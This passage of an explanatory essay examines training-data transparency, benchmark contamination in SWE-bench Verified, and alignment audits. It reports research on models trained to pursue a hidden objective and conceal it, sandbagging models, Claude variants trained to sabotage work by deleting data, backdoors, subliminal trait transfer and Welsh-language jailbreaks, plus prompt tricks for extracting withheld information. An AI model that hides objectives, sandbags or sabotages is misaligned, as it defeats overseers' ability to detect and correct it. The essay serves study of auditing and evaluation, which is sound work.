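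More precise figures would help her choose between assistants. If one developer reported 200 million tokens of Welsh and another 2 million, she would have some reason to prefer the first developer's assistant. But few developers publish such figures. Only two of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion on languages, and neither was open-source. When a corpus is fully published, though, anyone can count the Welsh in it. A test on recent medical questions in Welsh would be more informative than these numbers, because it would directly measure what she wants to know.

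Disclosure can more easily give her a reason not to rely on an answer. California, for example, requires developers to state when they collected the data. If collection ended in June 2025 and the health authorities changed the recommended dose that autumn, the model cannot have learned the new dose in training. Unless the assistant looks up current guidance, she should not trust it on the dose, however well it scored.

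She also needs to know which model the document describes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A summary published months earlier could therefore cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and a user who reread the summary would see no sign of the change.

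### Why developers withhold data

Competition is the reason developers give most openly for withholding details of their training data. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes such changes to companies' wish for an edge over rivals. xAI told the court that developers spend significant time and money finding good data. A rival that could see which data a developer used could skip some of that work.

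Wan and colleagues reply that commercial pressure doesn't force companies to be silent, since companies in the same market scored anywhere from 0 to 34 on the 34 indicators about what went into the model. This reply is only partly convincing. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask where the data came from. None of them leads the competition to build the most capable model, where a good data recipe is probably most valuable.

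Wan and colleagues note that copyright litigation also discourages companies from disclosing data, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that anyone can search a published corpus for copyrighted or personal material, while it is much harder to prove what a secret one contains. Legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. But the risk of lawsuits is not a valid argument against the EU's summaries, because they are partly meant to help rights holders discover infringements. Careless companies can also use this argument to justify secrecy, just as careful ones can.

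Privacy is a better reason for not publishing a whole corpus. Text from the web contains personal information, and a developer who released all of it would spread that information further. Methods for removing personal information are imperfect. Owners of proprietary data are also unlikely to let a developer publish what they have licensed to it. A developer that uses only text it can publish may have to give up high-quality sources, and its users may get a worse model. Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing a summary of their sources instead of the data, or by letting auditors inspect the data under agreed conditions, as IBM does.

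Zingg and colleagues write mainly about security. They argue that attackers can use knowledge of a model's data to improve their attacks, although access to the weights helps them more. They also doubt that openness removes the need for trust. Someone with the source code of an ordinary program can often rebuild it and check that the result matches their copy. Nobody can easily do this with a large language model, because training twice on the same data does not give the same weights, few organisations could afford to try, and the corpus is too large to read. A dishonest developer could publish one dataset and train on another, or hide a backdoor (a planted behaviour that a secret trigger activates) in a few documents among billions.

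This objection is strongest against a developer who sets out to deceive. Most of the faults that concern an ordinary user, such as test questions in the training data or too little text in her language, are unintentional, and an honest developer may have missed them. Zingg and colleagues agree that outsiders can search open data for benchmark questions. Auditors may also find faults in the data that are hard to see in a model's answers. The blind audit of a deliberately flawed model is relevant to this possibility.

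The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief supporting California in July 2026, objects to letting companies decide what to disclose. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. As the example of the Welsh mother suggests, the summaries published so far help people more as citizens asking, for example, whether a company trains on its users' data than as consumers deciding whether to believe an answer.

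Knowing how much of a test appeared in the training data would most help users judge a model's score on it, and the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply to this figure. A developer could report, for example, that 12 per cent of a test's questions appeared in its corpus, and give the score on the rest, without naming a supplier, republishing anyone's personal details or revealing its training recipe to rivals. A more likely obstacle is that the corrected score would usually be lower, so the first company to publish one would look worse than competitors that had not. Users would also still have to take the developer's word for the overlap figure.

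## SWE-bench Verified: a public test undermined by unknown training data

From August 2024 until early 2026, developers of leading models routinely announced their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether an AI system can fix real software. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code, bug reports and fixes are public, and AI developers train on such material. Hardly any of them disclose how much of a test their training data contained, so outsiders had to judge from the models' behaviour how far to trust the scores.

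Each problem begins with an issue, a user's report of a fault in the project. For example, the web framework Django once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must then pass every one of a set of tests that the model isn't shown. Some of these tests fail on the old code because of the fault, while others already pass and check that the patch broke nothing else.

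A company buying a coding assistant would overestimate it by reading a score of 80 per cent as four successful repairs in five, even if the model had seen none of the problems before. The faults were real, and a program marked the repairs, so a persuasive explanation could not raise the score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) review patches for three of the projects. Its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for the 32 per cent of original human repairs that they also rejected. The models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

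### Tests that rejected correct repairs

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified with the team behind the original SWE-bench because many of the original problems were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and that the screening removed 68.3 per cent of them. OpenAI also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems.

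In February 2026 it audited the set again. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were holding it back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

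- 49 had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution;
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the issue never mentioned;
- 7 had other faults.

In one problem with narrow tests, the tests call a function named *get_annotation*. The issue does not mention that name, so a correct repair under any other name fails. In another problem, with wide tests, the original programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The issue given to the model describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

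The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were invalid, after inspecting 40 of the 85 that none of five leading systems could solve.

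Flawed tests are unrelated to training data and would affect even a model that had never seen Django code. Tests like these make scores too low, whereas contamination makes them too high.

### Signs that models had seen the repairs

A model whose training data included a repair can sometimes pass a test that would otherwise be unfair. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called *edit_only*, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, a fact from the project's later release notes.

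OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct repairs, so another model checked each strong result to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. When GPT-5 supplied only the identifier of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the issue and the repair, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from code that another repair had deleted.

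These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish the number of problems affected, so the examples do not establish its further claim that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure. OpenAI may also have been glad to drop the test, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had the top scores for most of its history. But the evidence also counts against OpenAI's own model, and Anthropic later reported similar signs in its models.

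The flawed problems allow a rough check of how much seeing the repairs mattered. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6 per cent. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, which means about 30 failures. Even if all of these were among the 82 flawed problems, the model must have solved about 50 of the flawed ones. This does not prove memorisation, because the model may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but a score that high is hard to trust as a measure of ability.

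### The replacement also fails

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public problems. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect problems found 249. Most of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, but some had the opposite effect, because the tests checked so little that an incomplete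 repair could pass. The withdrawal concerned the design of the problems, so it is not further evidence of contamination.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does not explain the label and still cites the institute's earlier error estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether Epoch objects mainly to the tests or to contamination.

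### Why an outsider cannot correct the score

Suppose a model saw 30 per cent of the problems in training and solves 95 per cent of those, but only 60 per cent of the rest. Its reported score is

*0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 60 = 70.5 per cent*

For a company with private code, the relevant score is the 60, because the model has not seen that code either. Someone who has only the 70.5 cannot calculate the 60 from it, since many combinations give the same total.

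| Problems seen in training | Success on seen problems | Success on unseen problems | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 46.0% | 70.5% |

Memory may not explain the whole gap between seen and unseen problems, because problems that appear often online may also be easier. If the model would have solved 75 per cent of the seen problems without having seen them, contamination added only 6 points to its score (30 per cent of the 20-point difference), and it would have scored 64.5 per cent on a clean test of the same 500 problems.

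### How outsiders look for contamination

One approach is to give a model part of a problem and see whether it can supply the rest. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and revealed them to the model round by round, without any code. They then looked for details in its answers that the pieces had not contained. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65 per cent of the problems and could reproduce part of the fix or the tests on more than 18 per cent.

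The gap between 65 and 18 shows how much the figure depends on what counts as leakage. A model gains much less from having read an issue than from having read the repair. A capable model can also guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied shopping assistants), in which models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53 per cent of the time on material from outside it. The second figure suggests that the first reflects guessing as well as memory. The method can also miss contamination, because a model may benefit from having seen a repair that it can't recite.

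Others compare a model's patches with the human ones. Anthropic had a Claude model rate how likely each patch was to have come from memory, based on signs such as identical comments. With a deliberately low threshold for suspicion, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the problems from each of three SWE-bench tests. As Anthropic added the suspect problems back, the scores of two older models fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level. The company acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems.

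*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that the ten best entries on the public leaderboard scored up to 11.8 per cent lower on SWE-bench Verified once contaminated problems were removed. A drop of that size would take a score of 75 down to about 66. On problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, every entry's score fell by more than 20 per cent, though there are only about 42 such problems. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related test, scores fell by as much as 55.9 per cent. These drops do not measure the benefit of memory exactly, because a model might have solved some of the removed problems anyway.

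Comparing old questions with new ones is more direct, if they are equally difficult. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. It found most of the test's questions, with their answers, in its own training data. It then rewrote 100 of the questions so that they had different answers but were about as difficult. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So even when most of a test's questions are in the training data, the score may not be noticeably inflated.

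Comparing SWE-bench problems by date has revealed little about contamination. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) suggests that contamination has had little effect, citing the original SWE-bench paper's claim that a problem's difficulty does not depend on when its issue was resolved. But the collection dates from October 2023, and half the problems in the Verified set are from 2020 or earlier. Current models could have been trained on all of them, and then the older problems would have no special advantage. Brand and Denain mention a test of a related benchmark in which a model did better on issues from after its training data ended, but they discount the result because the sample was small and the newer issues may have been easier.

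A membership test tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how predictable the text is to the model. This requires the model's probabilities for each word, and *Cross-Context Verification* points out that most commercial models available only through an API do not provide them. Outsiders therefore cannot run this kind of test on those models.

Some researchers use a project's popularity as a rough stand-in for how often it appears in training data. *The Recall Trap* (2026) found that a technique for choosing which code to show a model helped about as much on the less popular projects as on the famous ones, so memorisation did not seem to explain its benefit. The paper calls this "a check, not a proof", because all 12 projects are popular and models may have seen every one.

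### New tests, private tests and disclosed overlap

The surest protection against memorised answers is to use questions that did not exist when the model's training data ended. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Claude Mythos Preview's training data ended, and the model scored 97.6 per cent on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 per cent under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the test itself, and two of the three judges were Anthropic models, so the marking may have been generous, but Mythos Preview could not have memorised the official solutions. This protection lasts only until developers next collect training data.

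Rewording tasks alone gives weaker protection. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts wrote new descriptions of coding tasks whose solutions were already public. The researchers checked whether models were reproducing those solutions and found much less similarity than memorisation would produce, though they add that this does not rule out contamination. Testers also have to stop a model from looking up the answer during the test. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human-written fix.

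Test makers can also write their questions privately. OpenAI recommends this and gives its own GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. Private questions are expensive to write, though, and outsiders can't inspect them for faults. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, keeps most of its questions private, and Epoch's audit of it corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Secrecy can therefore protect a test from contamination while hiding faulty questions. Test makers can find some of these with statistics, using a method described by Stanford University (2025) that flagged suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of which turned out to be flawed.

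Disclosing the overlap would help with tests that are already public, and it need not be complete to be useful. In the example, suppose the developer says only that the model saw 30 per cent of the problems. If the model solves seen problems at least as often as unseen ones, its success rate on the unseen ones must lie between

*(70.5 − 30) ÷ 0.70 = 57.9 per cent*

and 70.5 per cent. The lower limit assumes that it solved every problem it had seen. If the overlap were 5 per cent, the range would shrink to between 68.9 and 70.5, and a buyer could practically ignore the problem.

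### When contaminated scores still rank models

A common defence of SWE-bench Verified is that a buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. METR likewise does not tell people to stop using benchmarks to compare models. In the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the benchmark's co-creator Ofir Press replied that the test was saturated at 93.9 per cent but that anyone below that level still had room to improve.

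The defence works if contamination raises both scores by similar amounts. Suppose model A is the one from the example, and model B solves 65 per cent of unseen problems. If B also saw 30 per cent of the test and solves 95 per cent of what it saw, it scores 74 and correctly ranks above A, which scores 70.5. If B saw only 10 per cent, it scores 68 and ranks below A, although it is better at new work. Contamination then adds 10.5 points to A's score and 3 to B's, and the ranking is wrong because that 7.5-point difference is larger than A's 2.5-point lead. In general, a lead is reliable only if it is larger than the extra points the leader gained from contamination.

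A big lead usually holds up even if one model saw more of the test in training than the other. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview was 13.1 points ahead of Opus 4.6, and removing the suspect problems narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three SWE-bench tests. Anthropic made that comparison itself, with an imperfect detector and only among its own models, but only a large error could reverse the order. By contrast, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8 and 80.6 per cent, a difference of one problem in 500, which is too small to rank them when nobody outside the two companies knows which model had seen more of the test.

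Small leads are uncertain even among closely related models. Seven of the ten leading entries examined in *BenchChecker* used models from the Claude 4 family, and they lost between 8 and 11 per cent of their scores when the contaminated problems were removed. At a score of 75, the difference between those losses is about 2 points, enough to reorder neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. The difference could be larger between models from developers with different training data.

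Flawed problems may distort rankings less than scores, because they are unfair to every model that has not seen the answers. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Rankings can still mislead buyers, because a gap between two published scores may come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1 model solved 33 per cent of the problems with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 per cent with different ones.

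A company cannot tell from a ranking, even a correct one, how often the better model will fail. If two models score closely, or if failures would be serious, it will learn more by testing both on a sample of repairs from its own private code.

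## A blind audit of a model trained to please its reward model

A benchmark measures only what its makers thought to test. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o partly because none of its evaluations measured sycophancy. An alignment audit is a broader search, in which investigators look for undesirable behaviour in a model without knowing what they will find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well such audits work by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking four teams who knew nothing about the fault to find it.

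### Planting the objective

The fault was a tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not it helps the user. Marks and colleagues first invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model on generated documents that presented these biases as research findings. Next they trained it to act on 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to dishes that did not need it. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

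The model also acted on the other five biases, which the documents described but training had never rewarded. It seems to have learned something closer to a general rule of producing whatever reward models are said to prefer, since learning 47 separate habits would not explain these five. Ordinary sycophancy does not require such a rule, because training can reward agreement in a model that has no information about reward models.

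Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in a second model, which they trained in a similar way and released publicly (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). This model also applied the objective beyond the cases it was trained on, and attempts to expose the objective through conversation alone failed.

### How three teams found it and one did not

Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used several techniques:

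- They searched the training data. A team that noticed the chocolate could look for documents about it, and find one that described a whole family of biases.
- They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into components that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic. A component for reward-model bias that is active while the model writes a recipe is a strong clue.
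- They used prompts designed to get around the model's training. One technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which can bring out information that the model has learned to withhold as an assistant.

Samples of the training data seem to have mattered most. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the teams' success as relying heavily on them.

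The fourth team could observe the symptoms, but these seemed to have little in common. Putting chocolate in recipes and recommending bottled water too often look like unrelated quirks, and the fourth team did not have the documents that connected them. Asking the model was little use either, because its developers had trained it to conceal the answer.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams also differed in skill. The three successful teams all had both weights and data, so their success does not show how they would have done with only one of the two.

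### What an ordinary user could find

Someone using an assistant at home has less to work with than the fourth team, whose researchers were looking for a fault and could spend their time testing for one. A user sees a few answers on subjects she chose for other reasons, and the chocolate will not surprise her if two of the three recipes she asks for are desserts.

She may still notice a bad answer, such as a leek soup recipe that calls for chocolate, once she tastes the soup. But she will probably conclude only that the assistant gives bad soup recipes. A team that has found the objective can predict that the assistant will also misbehave on the other subjects in the documents, including ones where nobody has complained yet. Knowing the cause of an error helps people judge answers they have not checked, while a user's own record of errors helps only with similar questions.

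### An unusually helpful set of documents

The planted objective was easier to trace than most real faults would be, because the training data described it. Training data would not normally include a document explaining what a company's reward signals happen to favour. If an auditor had searched GPT-4o's training data in April 2025, she might have found many examples of agreeable answers, but probably no text stating that the update would make the model sycophantic.

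The exercise also included only one model, which was faulty, so no team could raise a false alarm about a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed harmless models with models that hid their abilities. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could retrain them.

### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat an audit and compare tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools had found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to fix on its first idea. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel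 and another process combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were again essential. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, so these rates may be too high.

A larger study tested whether access to the weights helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

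| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | No | 51.6% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role | No | 53.2% |
| Continuations of plain text, without the chat format | No | 58.0% |

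The three best tools did not need the weights. Tools that needed them raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one easier group of models, but lowered it by more than 3 points on the models trained most strongly against disclosure. Some of these tools produced so much irrelevant material that the agent followed false leads. Honesty steering, for example, often produced confessions to faults the model did not have.

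This only partly narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders. The best tools still require choosing the first words of the assistant's answer or removing the chat format, which a user cannot do in a chat window. They also worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against disclosure, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the tools searched the training data, so *AuditBench* does not test the kind of access that seems to have mattered most in the original audit.

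Two of the planted behaviours resemble the sycophancy of real assistants. The agent reliably identified constant flattery through ordinary chat, but it identified deference, or going along with users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64 runs. With the automated test conversations, it identified deference in 41 of 64 runs, although those conversations made its results slightly worse overall. Like the people in the trust experiments, the agent noticed praise more easily than agreement.

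Users also learn little by asking a model whether it has a hidden behaviour. Before the training against disclosure, models that had learned their behaviour from documents disclosed it on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models that had learned it from conversations disclosed it on about 9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger version of that training reduced both rates to 2 per cent or less. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted biases in clinical decisions, found that conversational audits succeeded more often on models that tended to state their bias. Tools that used the weights helped find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

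### A fault that appears only at work

Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five versions correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this about 3 per cent of the time.

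In its own summary, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent obscured it by averaging its scores over many conversations. The auditor found this evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. The task was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Customers would have had a harder time than the auditor detecting the sabotage. When the two subtler saboteurs worked on coding tasks from ordinary users, they committed blatant sabotage less than 1 per cent of the time, so a customer who carefully checked 30 tasks would have had at most a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of seeing any. The auditor succeeded because the agent had created situations where the fault was likely to appear, including simulated work inside Anthropic.

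Outsiders can now run some of these audits. Anthropic has released Petri, its tool for automated test conversations, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Users benefit if auditors publish what they find, but outside auditors still cannot search training data that the developer keeps secret.

### Tracing an answer to open data

A few developers publish nearly everything, so their models show how much open data would add. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI releases the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early version of the corpus, which had three trillion tokens. By 2025 the training data for the largest OLMo 2 model had grown to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including post-training data.

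Software can search that much text, though nobody can read it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from OLMo and shows where parts of it appear word for word in the training data. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur in the corpus, and keeps those least likely to be stock phrases. It estimates this by multiplying the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each passage, so long passages of rare words rank first. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how well their wording fits the question and the answer. This all takes about four and a half seconds, because the corpus has a sorted index, much like a book's.

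When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data. Unlike a user of a closed assistant, an OLMo user could then open the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

A match proves that the words are in the published corpus. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the matched document caused the answer or supports it. Suppose OLMo tells a parent to give "5 ml every four to six hours". The tool may find those words in a leaflet about a different medicine, or in a forum post by someone who was guessing. The model might have written the same sentence even if that document were not in the corpus, since thousands of others contain similar advice. Methods exist for estimating a document's influence on an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them unworkable for trillions of tokens.

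The absence of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code after renaming the variables. Every new name interrupted the match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. The tool would presumably also miss a source that a model had paraphrased.

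OLMoTrace also searches for passages, whereas the effects of approval training, such as agreeing with users, come from patterns across many examples. An outsider could look for these patterns in open post-training data, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with three public datasets. For a closed assistant, only the developer can do this.

### A trait that the data does not show

Even someone who read every training example could miss some influences on the model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning". They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than it had before training. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same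 original model.

A search of the student model's training data for "cat" would find nothing, because the data consists of numbers such as 412 and 533. Developers often train models on text from other models, so a trait could in principle pass from one model to the next without any auditor of the data noticing.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They worked mainly with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and usually trained it with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In one experiment, training on the numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the share was only 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The effect also depended on the size of the trained addition, and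 it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

Because pretraining adjusts all the weights, this makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for a large assistant's behaviour, but does not rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they trained them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. Treutlein and colleagues also saw a possible case of subliminal learning. They had removed the instructions to commit sabotage from one saboteur's training examples, but when prompted with "The next time I'm deployed", the model continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

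Testing the student is the obvious way to find such a trait, but it works only if someone thinks to ask about animals. Data searches and behavioural tests therefore catch different faults. In the original audit, a team could use a strange recipe to decide what to search for in the data, then use the documents it found to choose its next tests.

### What full openness costs

Open data leaves some uncertainty about where a model came from. Zingg and colleagues, who count OLMo among the fully transparent models, point out that open training data often includes text written by models that are not transparent. A reader can inspect that text but not the system that produced it, so a subliminal trait would go unnoticed. Outsiders can retrain parts of a model to check roughly whether it matches the published data, but methods that verify the whole training process have so far worked only for models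 of about a billion parameters.

The same information can help both users and attackers. An attacker could count the Welsh text in an open corpus, just as the Welsh mother could. If there was little of it, the attacker could write harmful requests in Welsh, because safety training tends to work less well in languages that are rare in the data. According to Zingg and colleagues, a likely reason is that the model has learned the language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise it as harmful.

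Faults in an open model are also harder to correct. Small adjustments to the weights often fail to remove a fault and sometimes only hide it, while retraining from scratch is expensive. People who have downloaded the model can keep using the old version and may never hear of a better one. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o from all ChatGPT users because it had never given them the weights.
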